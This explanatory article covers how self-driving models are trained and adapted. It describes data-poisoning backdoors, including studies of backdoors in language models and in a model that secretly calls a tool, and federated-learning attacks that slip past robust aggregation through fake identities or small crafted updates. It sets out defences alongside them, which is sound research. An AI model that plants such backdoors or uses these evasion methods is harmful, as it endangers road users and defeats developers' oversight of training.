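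They poisoned 5 per cent of the clips used to fine-tune the world model and gave the action model only clean data. When the yellow rider was visible in all four input frames, the world model predicted a road without the rider 92.5 per cent of the time. In 86.2 per cent of cases, the world model erased the rider and the action model planned to keep going when it should have given way. That rate was still 70 per cent with half as much poisoned data, compared with 12.5 per cent in a system fine-tuned on clean data.

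On clean clips, the poisoned system predicted paths slightly more accurately than the clean system did.

The backdoor was less precise than the attackers would want. A rider in blue triggered it 24.6 per cent of the time, and a yellow bicycle 31.4 per cent. Both rates are well above 12.5 per cent, so a developer that tested the system on enough oncoming cyclists of any colour would have had a good chance of noticing a problem.

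It is also unclear how many scenes these percentages are based on. The paper lists 28 validation clips with the trigger for the 5 per cent setting, but 12.5 per cent of 28 is 3.5, which is not a whole number of clips. The tests were open-loop, so they did not measure collisions.

All three experiments used a game, a simulator or a research dataset, and none reported a confirmed poisoning of a production fleet. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that fleets are safe, because a successful backdoor could look like an ordinary software mistake, and outsiders rarely see the training data they would need to tell the difference.

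### Does a large fleet dilute an attack?

A few clips with accidental errors in a common scene generally have little effect among millions of good ones. But research on language models suggests that a few clips could be enough to plant a backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked in every size of model with 250, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

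They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

Some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a smaller language model, with a backdoor that makes it secretly call a software tool. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, but it commonly did from about 1,000. Clean data helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. A large clean dataset can therefore make a backdoor harder to notice without making it harder to plant.

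In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three kinds of backdoor worked between 57 and 100 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, and never worked at 0.1 per cent. The dataset stayed the same size, so the share and the number of poisoned examples both fell to a tenth, and either could explain the result.

Whether clean data dilutes an attack probably depends on how often it contains the trigger. Suppose an attacker gets 250 clips into a fleet's training data, and the cue occurs naturally in a share *q* of the *N* clean clips. Among all the clips that show the cue, the attacker's share is:

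250 ÷ (250 + *qN*)

A large fleet mainly dilutes attacks whose cues are common in clean clips. If two cars pass the recording car together in one clip out of 1,000, a million clean clips contain 1,000 examples of the right response, and the attacker's share of the clips with that cue is 20 per cent. With ten million clean clips, it falls to 2.4 per cent. If the cue is a symbol that the attacker invented, no clean clip contains it, and the attacker's share stays at 100 per cent however large the fleet becomes.

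The figure of 250 doesn't apply to driving. A phrase is identical every time it appears, but an object's distance and lighting change from one camera frame to the next. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than steering into another lane at the right moment. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data, and they didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that language models normally get. Driving models often go through reinforcement learning and distillation, which might weaken a backdoor or pass it on.

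The number of poisoned recordings can understate the number of poisoned training examples. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a robot backdoor in which the attackers replaced only five of 500 recorded demonstrations, but each demonstration contained many training examples. The same problem can arise with driving clips, which may contain hundreds of frames.

The driving experiments can't show how much dilution helps, because they varied the share of poisoned data in datasets of fixed size. A better test would fix the number of poisoned clips and add ten or a hundred times as many clean ones. Until someone does this with a driving model, developers shouldn't count on the size of their fleet as a defence.

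Attackers can't add as much poisoned data as they like, either. Chen and colleagues found that normal driving got worse as they raised the poisoned share from 10 to 40 per cent. *State Backdoor* (2026) reports that poisoning 10 per cent of the data for robot arms made the attack work more than 90 per cent of the time, and that adding more began to disturb normal operation.

### Catching poisoned records

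A developer can start by recording which car sent each clip, who labelled it and who changed it afterwards. If the cars sign their uploads, an outsider can't upload clips that appear to come from one of them. For a public dataset, the developer can store a hash of the version its engineers examined and reject any copy that doesn't match. These measures don't prove that a clip is genuine, because a signed clip may still show a staged scene. The records are most useful after someone discovers an attack, because engineers can then remove everything from the same source and retrain.

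Developers can also limit how much any one source contributes. If an attack needs 250 clips and the developer accepts at most five from each car, the attacker needs 50 cars. Similar limits per location and per annotator would make it harder to stage the same scene repeatedly or mislabel it hundreds of times. These limits do little against an insider who can change them, and they sometimes exclude good data, such as clips from the one car that regularly passes a difficult junction.

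People can review the clips before training. If they look at a random share *s* of the data and recognise a poisoned clip with probability *p*, the chance that they catch at least one of *k* poisoned clips is about:

1 − (1 − *sp*)^*k*

If reviewers check 1 per cent of a million clips, 250 of which are poisoned, and recognise every poisoned clip they see, they have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. But a reviewer might well miss a few odd pixels in a clip of good driving. If reviewers recognise only one in ten of the poisoned clips they see, the chance falls to 22 per cent.

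The automatic checks that catch accidental errors can also help catch manipulated data. The riders in *BadDreamer* existed only in the camera images, so lidar recordings of the same moments would show nothing where the riders appeared. The riders also vanished between one frame and the next. Either clue would be enough to flag the clip. A real person who dressed up and rode past the car would pass both checks, but the following frames would also show the rider, so the model would not learn from the clip that riders disappear.

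After training, engineers can search the model for a trigger by looking for a small change to the input that produces the same strange action in many different scenes. This is practical for a patch that always has the same shape, but much harder for a manoeuvre, because there are so many combinations of cars, speeds and timings. Chen and colleagues note that most existing defences assume a fixed visual trigger and can't be applied directly to their own trigger.

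The researchers tried two other defences during training. Smoothing the recorded paths of vehicles reduced failures from 100 per cent to between 21 and 31 per cent when the backdoor made the car brake, but had no effect when it made the car turn left. Limiting how much each record could change the weights, and adding random noise, left the failure rate at 100 per cent for both braking and turning left. They think this was because the poisoned records didn't have an unusually large effect on the weights. Limiting the effect of single records is also poorly suited to stopping an attack that uses a tenth of the dataset.

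Another approach is to watch for triggers while the model is running. CleanSight, the defence in the study of vision-language models, looks for parts of an image that draw an abnormal amount of the model's attention. With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, it detected at least 97 per cent of the triggers, but it also raised a false alarm on 1 to 7 per cent of normal inputs. If these rates held for driving, a car that makes ten decisions a second would have a false alarm about every 1.4 to 10 seconds on average.

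Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found it slowly did in their language models. But if the poisoned clips are still in the fleet's dataset, the model learns the backdoor again each time it is retrained.

### Fifty models and a vote

All of these defences depend on recognising something suspicious. An alternative is to limit the effect of a few bad records, even if nobody finds them.

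*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash function assigns each record to a part based only on the record's contents, so adding one record can't move any of the others. The system outputs the most common answer among the models. Because each record is in only one part, adding or removing it can change only one model.

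Suppose 50 models look at a sign, and 38 say "stop" while 12 say "yield". In the worst case, each record that the attacker adds takes one vote from "stop" and gives it to "yield". After *r* records, the vote is:

38 − *r* for "stop", 12 + *r* for "yield"

With 12 added or removed records, "stop" still wins by 26 votes to 24. With 13, the vote is tied at 25 each, and with 14, "stop" loses. The result is therefore guaranteed for up to 13 such records if the rule for ties favours "stop", and for up to 12 if it favours "yield".

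The guarantee is weaker for records that the attacker alters in place. The new contents may move a record to a different part of the data, which affects both the model trained on the old part and the model trained on the new one. The guarantee then covers only six altered records. A developer can avoid this by assigning records according to something the attacker can't change. Each altered record then affects only one model, and the limit is 12 or 13 again.

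A fleet operator could also put all the data from one car into the same part. The guarantee would then cover 12 or 13 cars that sent manipulated clips, however many each one sent.

This defense also works against backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, as long as the trigger can't fool models trained on clean data. The 38 to 12 vote has to be the vote on the picture that contains the trigger. If an altered sign would fool most of the clean models, the guarantee applies to a wrong answer.

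The method reduces accuracy, because each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tried it on 39,209 pictures of German traffic signs. With 50 models, the vote was right for 89.2 per cent of the test signs, while a single model averaged 73.9 per cent. For at least half of the signs, the vote was right and guaranteed to stay the same if up to 20 training pictures were added or removed. With 100 models, accuracy fell to 55.9 per cent and the guarantee covered only four pictures, because the individual models were so inaccurate that their votes were close.

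If the attacker can change only the labels, each model can still learn from all the pictures, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 50 models, this method was 97.1 per cent accurate, and half of the signs were safe against 25 changed labels. It would suit a developer that trusts the pictures from its cars but not the work of its labelling contractor.

Even when all the models agree, the vote is guaranteed to withstand at most half as many poisoned clips as there are models, so withstanding 250 would take at least 500 models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that voting defences in general assume that poisoned records are a small fraction of the dataset.

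Splitting the data is particularly bad for rare scenes. If a developer divides 40 clips of police officers among 50 models at random, about 45 per cent of the models get none. With 500 models, 92 per cent get none, so most of the voting models would have no training example of an officer stopping traffic. The defence would therefore make the car worse at handling a situation that already causes trouble.

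The models also have to be independent of one another. If all 50 start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in its weights reaches all of them, and they could vote unanimously for the attacker's answer. A shared labelling program causes the same problem.

### Why steering is harder to protect than a sign

Several models can classify a traffic sign by majority vote because each sign has one meaning from a short list. This is harder for steering angles, since 50 models may output 50 slightly different numbers, none of which has a majority.

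*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) avoids this problem by taking the median of the models' answers. Suppose the 50 angles are sorted from left to right and the car uses the midpoint of the 25th and 26th. An attacker who controls 12 models can at worst push those 12 answers to one end, so the result still lies between the 13th and 38th of the original angles.

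This guarantees that the prediction stays within a range, but not that it stays the same. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes the guarantee in the same way, with a chosen lower and upper limit on the prediction. On an empty, straight road, the 13th and 38th angles may be almost identical, which would make the range narrow and the guarantee useful.

Near an obstacle, the guaranteed range of steering angles can be useless. Suppose 26 models would pass a parked van on the left and 24 on the right, all by the same angle. The median is a left turn, which is safe. One poisoned record can change a single model's answer and make the split 25 to 25. The median is then the midpoint between left and right, which is straight ahead into the van. The guaranteed range lies between two safe angles but includes unsafe ones.

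The models could vote on "left" or "right" before calculating an angle, which turns the decision back into classification. This avoids a crash caused by steering between the two, but the guarantee for a 26-to-24 vote still covers at most one poisoned record.

*COPA* (2022) applies partition voting to tasks that, like driving, consist of many decisions in a row. It assigns each recorded drive as a whole to one part and calculates, for every time step, how many poisoned drives the vote can withstand. At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving takes 600 votes. If 599 are unanimous and one is 26 to 24, the whole minute is only as well protected as that one vote.

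A car that chooses from a short list of actions stays on the same path as long as poisoned records don't change the winner of any vote. When steering is continuous, though, a poisoned record can shift the angle slightly within the guaranteed range and take the car off its original path. The ranges calculated for that path then no longer apply, and small shifts can build up, as AutoVLA's mistakes did in closed-loop simulation.

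Partition voting is therefore more promising for questions with a few possible answers, such as what a sign means or whether an officer is telling traffic to stop. A developer could also run the vote while labelling recordings in the data centre, where using 50 models wouldn't slow a car down. This could keep a few bad records from changing the labels, but it wouldn't correct a recording in which the owner deliberately drove badly.

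## Learning in each car and combining the results

The defences against poisoning described so far mostly rely on the developer being able to check the recordings. In federated learning, the recordings stay in the cars. Each car trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed weights to a server, which combines them into one new model. Part of the learning happens in the vehicle, as in online learning, but the manufacturer can still test the new model before any car drives with it.

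### What the car does and what the server does

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google, with phones in mind. In a fleet, the server would pick a random group of cars and send them its current model. Each car would train its copy for a while on its own recordings and send back the resulting weights. The server then averages them, giving more influence to cars that trained on more examples:

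*w*(new) = sum over all cars of (*n*ₖ ÷ *n*) × *w*ₖ

*w*ₖ stands for the weights from car *k*, *n*ₖ for the number of examples it trained on, and *n* for the total. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. One car trains on 100 clips and moves it to 0.60, and another trains on 300 clips and moves it to 0.52. The new value is (100 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.52) ÷ 400 = 0.54. The server sends this value to the cars, and the next round begins.

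The cars should start each round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The averaged network did badly when the two networks started from different random weights, but it beat both when they started from the same ones.

A car doesn't have to drive with an untested model, because it can store both the released version, which controls the car, and a separate copy used only for training. After enough rounds, the server's model becomes a candidate for the next release and goes through the same tests as a centrally trained one. A manufacturer could instead let each car drive with its own training copy between releases, but that would be online learning.

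### Reasons to leave the recordings in the car

One reason to train in the car is to save bandwidth, since the car could learn from driving that it would never upload. But an update is as big as the model. If a driving network had a billion weights of two bytes each, a car would have to download 2 gigabytes and upload another 2 in every round. The same upload could carry 40 clips of 50 megabytes each, so training in the car saves bandwidth only if the car learns from many more than 40 clips per round. Kamp, Adilova and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Decentralized Deep Learning by Dynamic Model Averaging*, cut the communication to about a tenth of what averaging at regular intervals needs.

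Another reason is privacy. Tesla's workers in Utah watch clips from customers' cars, which nobody would need to do with federated learning. The updates can still reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update to a simple text model can show exactly which words a person typed, although a large network's combined updates are much harder to read.

The recordings also lack the correct answers that a model needs for training. On a phone keyboard, the next word a person types is the correct answer. A driver's steering can serve the same purpose, but a driverless car has no driver. Annotators can't label recordings that never leave the car, and no one can check whether the driving was good. If an owner rolls through stop signs, the car will train on that behavior.

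Training also needs more computing per frame than driving, because the program must calculate how the error depends on each weight. A car could train while parked and charging, much as McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part while charging.

Averaging is harder when local conditions differ. In *FedE2E*, Lian and López (2026) trained networks to drive in a simulator, using recordings from four simulated towns. Each town had its own participant, which represented a company or research institution rather than a single car. The four networks had driving scores between 30 and 50 out of 100, but averaging them once produced a network that scored 7. That network completed only 8 per cent of the average route, which probably explains why it also had the smallest penalty for traffic violations.

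After five rounds of averaging, the score rose to 58.5, fairly close to the 63.3 of a network trained centrally on all four towns. Lian and López also used three of the networks as teachers for a new one, which scored 55.9 after a single upload from each participant, but the server needed its own labelled recordings. The experiment included no attackers.

### One bad car among ten

To corrupt a model trained on a central dataset, an attacker has to supply recordings that lead the training program to the wrong weights, but in federated learning, an attacker who has hacked a car can make it send any weights directly.

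It's easiest to see the effect on a single weight. Suppose ten cars have trained on equal amounts of data. Nine propose raising the weight by 0.1, and the tenth proposes lowering it by 5. The mean is:

(9 × 0.1 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.41

One car has reversed the direction that the other nine agreed on, and it could also have chosen the exact result. To get a mean of −1, it would send −10.9. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one participant who knows the others' proposals can choose the result of any weighted average that gives every participant a nonzero weight.

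The server could refuse very large changes, but moderate ones also do damage. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) divided a collection of handwritten digits among 40 machines and gave two of the machines wrong labels, such as 9 for every 0. With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent.

Yin and colleagues studied two replacements for the mean. One, the coordinate-wise median, is the median of the proposed changes, taken separately for each weight. For the ten cars it gives +0.1. It would still give +0.1 if four cars proposed −5, because the two middle values would both come from honest cars. If five cars proposed −5, it would give −2.45.

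The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one car's value from each end leaves eight proposals of +0.1. The server has to choose in advance a share at least as large as the share of bad cars. If two cars proposed −5 and the server dropped only one value from each end, the result would be −0.54. Trimming a larger share, up to just under half at each end, protects against more bad cars but discards more of what honest cars have learned. In the digit experiment, the median brought accuracy back to 87.2 per cent and the trimmed mean to 86.9.

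Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares whole updates instead of single weights. If there are *n* cars and the server wants protection against *f* bad ones, each car gets a score:

score = sum of squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 closest other updates

The server uses the update with the lowest score. With ten cars and *f* = 1, Krum compares each car's update with its seven closest neighbours. An honest car in the example scores 0 and the bad one scores 7 × 5.1², or about 182, so Krum picks +0.1. It counts only the closest neighbours because some attackers could otherwise send extreme values to drag the centre of the group towards another attacker's update. Krum's guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 to be less than *n*, so it holds for at most three bad cars in ten.

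Krum discards everything the other nine cars learned. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Engineers already preferred MultiKrum when *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it resists bad participants.

### Twenty cars learn traffic lights

In *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, Mia and Amini (2025) tested these rules on traffic-light recognition. They divided a public set of traffic-light images unevenly among 20 simulated vehicles, made five of them attackers, and ran 200 rounds with each of 14 combining rules and seven attacks.

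Plain averaging was 99.7 per cent accurate without an attack and stayed at about 98 per cent or above in six of the seven attacks, including one with wrong labels. In the seventh, the attackers trained on images with a backdoor trigger and then magnified their updates, and accuracy fell to 51.3 per cent. Against the same attack, the median reached 99.0 per cent, the trimmed mean 99.4 and Krum 98.6. An attack designed specifically for Krum reduced its accuracy to 84.3 per cent. The median and trimmed mean never fell below 98 per cent.

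These figures measure overall accuracy, so the trigger could still have worked even when the score was 99 per cent. The vehicles only classified pictures. Lian and López's networks did drive, but they weren't tested against attackers. A developer would need to test driving networks under attack, because a small change in the weights could matter much more once driving errors build up.

### One attacker posing as many cars

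All of these limits depend on the number of participants, and one attacker can pose as several. *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (2021) describes a vehicle that sends updates under invented or stolen identities. The vehicle could arouse suspicion if it invented more cars than would fit in its traffic lane. If the bad car among the ten used ten identities, the server would receive ten proposals of −5 and nine of +0.1, and the median would be −5.

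False identities can make up at least half of the cars in a round even when they are a minority of the fleet, because the server picks only some cars each time. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 registered cars are false and the server picks ten at random. The chance that at least five of them are false is only 3.3 per cent, but the chance that this happens at least once in 100 rounds is 96 per cent. Picking 100 cars per round would make a false majority practically impossible.

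A fleet can give less weight to cars that send suspiciously similar updates, but attackers may be able to get around this by varying theirs. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) proposes a defence of this kind, called FoolsGold. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports an experiment with hospital records in which FoolsGold worked even when 60 per cent of the participants were false, while the median and Krum failed at 50 per cent. When the attackers added a different random change to each false update, the honest hospitals' updates resembled one another more than the false ones did, so FoolsGold reduced the honest hospitals' weight instead. By round 26, five false participants had all the influence.

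Honest cars on similar roads could have the same problem. In Mia and Amini's experiment, FoolsGold reached only 51.2 per cent accuracy without any attack.

A manufacturer can do better, because it knows which cars it has built and can accept only updates signed by those cars, with one vote per car. An attacker then has to break into real cars or steal their signing keys. But McMahan and colleagues suggest sending updates without identifying information to protect privacy, which makes it harder to enforce one vote per car.

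### Small lies and honest cars in the snow

The ten-car example is unusually easy because the honest cars agree exactly. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which they don't. Three honest participants propose −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3, which average +0.1. Two attackers propose −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the minority has reversed the direction of the change. The attackers could get the same result by sending −0.1 each, and nobody could tell their proposals from the first honest participant's.

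The server may repeat such an error in every round. Fifty changes of −0.1 add up to −5, the change the crude attacker tried to make all at once. In practice, the honest cars' updates would probably counteract this as the weight moved further from the value that fits their data. But *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) found that a corrupt minority could use small, carefully chosen changes to sharply reduce an image classifier's accuracy or plant a backdoor without being detected by existing defences. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports that, in an experiment with ten participants, Krum chose the single malicious update in most rounds.

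Bareilles and colleagues show that some of this error is unavoidable. Let *V* be the average squared distance of the honest proposals from their own mean. In the worst case, any robust rule will miss that mean by at least:

squared error = *f* ÷ (*n* − 2*f*) × *V*

For ten cars, that is *V*/8 with one bad car and 2*V* with four. Attackers are harder to detect when the honest cars' results differ more, and results from cars that drive in different places will differ a lot.

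The tenth car's −5 may also be legitimate, for example if it was the only car that had driven on snow. The median would still be +0.1, and the fleet would lose what that car had learned about snow. A filter on a central dataset can also discard useful, unusual data, but an engineer can watch the discarded clip and put it back.

The server could combine updates from cars in snowy regions separately, so that they no longer look like outliers, but an attacker would need fewer cars to take over a smaller group. The server could also request recordings from a car whose update looks unusual, but keeping those recordings private was one of the main reasons for using federated learning.

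### Hiding the updates from the server

An update can reveal something about the recordings, so engineers may want to hide each car's update even from the server. One way is for each pair of cars to agree on a random number, which one car adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks meaningless, but the random numbers cancel out when the server adds up all the updates.

The server now receives only the total, which in the ten-car example is −4.1. Nine cars proposing +0.1 and one proposing −5 would give this total, but so would ten cars that each proposed −0.41. The server therefore can't calculate a median, trim the extremes or compare neighbours.

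Updates can be kept private and still be checked if each one is split among several computers, which carry out the checks together. Each computer's part is meaningless on its own. Mia and Amini tried this with FLTrust, a rule that favours updates pointing in a similar direction to one the server calculates from its own trusted data. Fifty rounds took 14 hours and needed about 14 times as much communication as plain averaging under the same protection, which took 4 hours.

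Even then, the engineers learn only that an update was unusual, not whether it came from an attacker, a broken camera or a snowy road. Undoing an attack is also harder than with a central dataset, where they can delete the attacker's clips and retrain. In federated learning, a bad update affects the starting point for every later round, so they may have to go back to the weights from before the attack and repeat the training. By then, some cars may have deleted their recordings.

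*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes recording where each update came from. This would help engineers find the training round to go back to, but would reduce privacy somewhat. The paper's design rejects updates that differ too much from the majority, so it still depends on most cars being honest.

### Do carmakers use it?

Carmakers have taken part in the research. Two of Kamp's co-authors worked at Volkswagen Group Research, and their paper names autonomous driving as a possible use. The earlier work that Lian and López review, on predicting steering angles and controlling vehicles, also consists of experiments. The 2026 security design would use federated learning to detect cyberattacks, so it wouldn't change how a car drives.

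None of this shows that a manufacturer uses federated learning for the driving behaviour of cars on sale, though a company could do so without publishing it. Tesla and Waymo both say they collect recordings and train on them centrally. Waymo would have less to gain from switching to federated learning, because it can retrieve its robotaxis' recordings itself. The method would suit a carmaker better if privacy rules stopped it from collecting its customers' recordings or moving them between countries.

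## Systems that adjust themselves while driving

A car can also start using what it learns without waiting for a software release.

Some hazards are gone before a software release can address them. Waymo took nine days to begin sending out its fix for the towed pickup, but the second car hit the truck about two minutes after the first. Ice from a water main that bursts on a freezing evening may last only one night, so a fleet that retrains every few weeks would learn about it after it had melted.

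Cars also differ from one another, and each one changes as it ages. The distance a car needs to brake to a stop is:

distance = *v*² ÷ (2μ*g*)

Here *v* is the speed, *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, and μ is the grip between tyres and road. At 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, a car needs 14 metres to stop if μ is 0.8, as on a dry road, and 57 metres if it is 0.2, as on packed snow. A model trained on a whole fleet's data may suit the average car better than one with worn tyres.

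Other faults are so local that a manufacturer may never get around to fixing them. A car that misjudges the dip at the end of its owner's driveway will do so every morning, while a person would get used to the dip within a week. Society lets people learn this way on public roads, and a self-driving car would start with far more driving experience than any seventeen-year-old.

Not all of this supports changing the driving model, though. If the first Waymo car had learned only for itself, the second would still have hit the pickup. To prevent that, the first car would have had to send its change to the second, which would have had to adopt it untested, all within two minutes. A car can also estimate grip. *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control at the Limits of Handling* (Svensson, Bujarbaruah and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that takes a prediction of the friction ahead and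 limits its planned tyre forces to match. A car like this can brake earlier on ice without changing its software, so engineers can test it on roads with and without ice before release.

### A few numbers within fixed limits

Cars with adaptive transmissions already use the narrowest kind of online learning on public roads. Comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, does something similar with steering. It runs on many makes of car, and its developers can't know in advance exactly how each car will respond. *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd* shows how openpilot estimates three properties of the car during a drive: the steering ratio (how many degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels), the stiffness of the tyres, and the steering angle at which the car goes straight.

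The program compares how fast the car turns with how fast it should turn. If the tyres don't slip, the relationship is roughly:

turning rate = speed × steering-wheel angle ÷ (steering ratio × wheelbase)

For a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a steering ratio of 15, turning the steering wheel 10 degrees at 20 metres per second should turn the car at 4.9 degrees per second. If the sensors measure only 4.6, a ratio of 16 fits better, and the program moves its estimate towards 16.

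The program marks its estimates as invalid if the steering ratio falls below half or rises above twice the standard value for that model of car, or if the stiffness falls below a fifth or rises above five times its standard value. It also stops learning when the car is moving very slowly, when the steering wheel is more than 45 degrees off centre, or when the motion readings look unreliable. If a calculation produces something that isn't a number, the program starts again from the standard values.

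Comma.ai's program saves its estimates once a minute for the next drive, but it resets the tyre stiffness after every drive. According to a comment in the code, wet roads can lower the stiffness estimate, which would then be too low on the next drive, and the program has no way to detect this.

A second program learns how much sideways acceleration a given steering command produces. According to *comma steering control*, it was introduced in version 0.9.0. It can change this ratio by at most 30 per cent from its preset value, and its estimate of friction in the steering mechanism by at most 50 per cent. It learns only above 15 metres per second, in gentle turns, when the driver isn't steering, and it needs 4,000 measurements before it changes anything.

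Because of these limits, engineers can test the whole permitted range. Suppose the preset factor is 2 and a bend requires a sideways acceleration of 0.6 metres per second squared. The command is 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3. Learning can change the factor to anything from 1.4 to 2.6, so the command for the same bend can range from 0.43 down to 0.23. If the car is safe at both ends and behaves smoothly in between, it is safe whatever factor it learns. With three such numbers, engineers have eight combinations of extremes to test.

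On the road, software enforces the limits and the driver supervises how the car drives. The network that decides where to drive doesn't learn in the car. During offline training, Comma.ai adds random delays and steering errors to the simulated drives so that the network can tolerate differences between cars, as *openpilot 0.11* describes.

### Learning from confidence instead of answers

Test-time adaptation goes further and changes weights inside the neural network. The car has no labels for what its cameras pick up, so the usual substitute is the network's own confidence. If a detector gives a probability *q* that there is a pedestrian ahead, its uncertainty, or entropy, is:

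*H* = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

The entropy is highest, 0.69, when *q* is 0.5, and falls to 0.33 when *q* is 0.9 or 0.1. In fog, many outputs move closer to 0.5. The program calculates how each adjustable weight affects the entropy and shifts the weights to lower it, just as training shifts weights to lower the error.

The program usually adjusts only the weights in the network's normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the values passing through. Fog and darkness affect the whole image in a similar way, so a small correction to these weights can undo part of their effect.

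But lower entropy means only that the network is more certain. If fog has reduced the detector's estimate for a real pedestrian to 0.4, the quickest way to lower that output's entropy is to push it towards zero.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, measured how much this signal helps by itself. They added heavy noise to recorded camera images and gave them to UniAD, a network that both perceives the scene and plans a path. The share of its plans that would have led to a collision rose from 0.29 to 0.95 per cent. Adapting the network to make its perception more confident lowered the share only to 0.92 per cent.

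### Centaur adjusts the planner

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to planning. It starts with Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores 8,192 possible paths and takes the best one. Centaur picks 100 of these paths, sorts them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each. The entropy of these five totals is zero if one direction has the whole score, and about 1.6 if all five are equal.

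Before each plan, Centaur makes one small change to lower this entropy, adjusting only the weights in the part of the network that scores the paths. It averages the changes calculated from four recent frames. This can help when one path scores unusually high but the others in the same direction score badly. In one roundabout scene, Hydra-MDP picked such a path to the left, into oncoming traffic, while Centaur went right.

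Centaur raised the score on navtest, a public set of recorded driving scenes, from 90.3 to 92.6 out of 100. That closed about half the gap to the human drivers in the recordings, who scored 94.8. On 229 particularly difficult scenes, the score rose from 56.5 to 74.1. This larger gain may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose those scenes partly because Hydra-MDP did badly on them, and almost any different planner would do better on such a set.

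In the 11 difficult scenes that involved yielding, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. Eleven scenes are too few to prove much, but a developer would want to explain that drop before releasing an update, and can't do so if the car updates itself before every plan.

Confidence was also a poor guide to failure. Sima and colleagues counted 15.6 per cent of Hydra-MDP's plans as failures and used high entropy as a warning sign. They define a failure as a score of zero, which doesn't fit an average score of 90.3, so the exact share is doubtful. High entropy flagged 62.8 per cent of the failures, but their accuracy figures imply that only about a third of the warnings were correct. In the other 37 per cent of failures, the planner was wrong without being especially uncertain, so making it more certain could do little to help.

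The adjustment also takes time. On a data-centre processor, planning with a close variant of Centaur took about 312 milliseconds instead of 244. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers another 2 metres in that extra time. Sima and colleagues expect to save some of it by calculating the changes in parallel.

Centaur's developers haven't tested it in closed-loop driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that this version of the benchmark takes one plan and follows it for a few seconds while the surrounding traffic moves as recorded. That makes it essentially an open-loop test, and AutoVLA's results showed how misleading those can be.

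A car can also improve its plans while driving without changing its weights. *DriveTTO* (2026) uses the paths a frozen planner suggests to search for better ones, and scores 95.5 on navtest. This score isn't directly comparable with Centaur's because the underlying planners differ. But it weakens the argument that a car has to change its weights to benefit from extra computation. Engineers can also test a frozen planner with a search attached as they would any other fixed version.

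### Comparing a prediction with where the car went

Fang and colleagues added a second signal. The program compares the car's actual position with the position the model predicted a moment earlier, then changes the weights to reduce both this difference and the entropy of perception.

Across six driving models, between 1,180 and 30,210 weights were adjusted per model, or about 0.01 per cent of the total on average. (The figure in the paper's text is 0.11 per cent, about ten times the share calculated from its own counts.) Each adjustment took 20 milliseconds on average, again on a data-centre processor.

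Two automatic checks limit each change. The program keeps every adjustable weight within 0.005 of a moving average of its recent values. Because the average moves along with the weights, this limits how fast they change but not how far they can eventually go. The program then recalculates the old prediction with the new weights, and keeps the new weights only if the result is closer than the original prediction to where the car ended up.

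Adaptation with both signals and both checks cut UniAD's collision rate in heavy noise from 0.95 to 0.72 per cent, which was still two and a half times the rate with clear images. Without the second check, the rate was 0.96 per cent, slightly worse than with no adaptation. Using only the position signal, with the checks in place, brought the planned paths closer to the real ones but raised the collision rate to 0.99 per cent.

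Averaged over the six models, the method reversed 30 per cent of the increase in collisions caused by noise and 36 per cent of the loss in path accuracy. Fog had hardly affected UniAD's collision rate, and adaptation lowered it from 0.32 to 0.31. On NAVSIM, the framework behind navtest, seven planners each got a single adjustment before planning and recovered an average of 9 per cent of the performance they had lost to noise.

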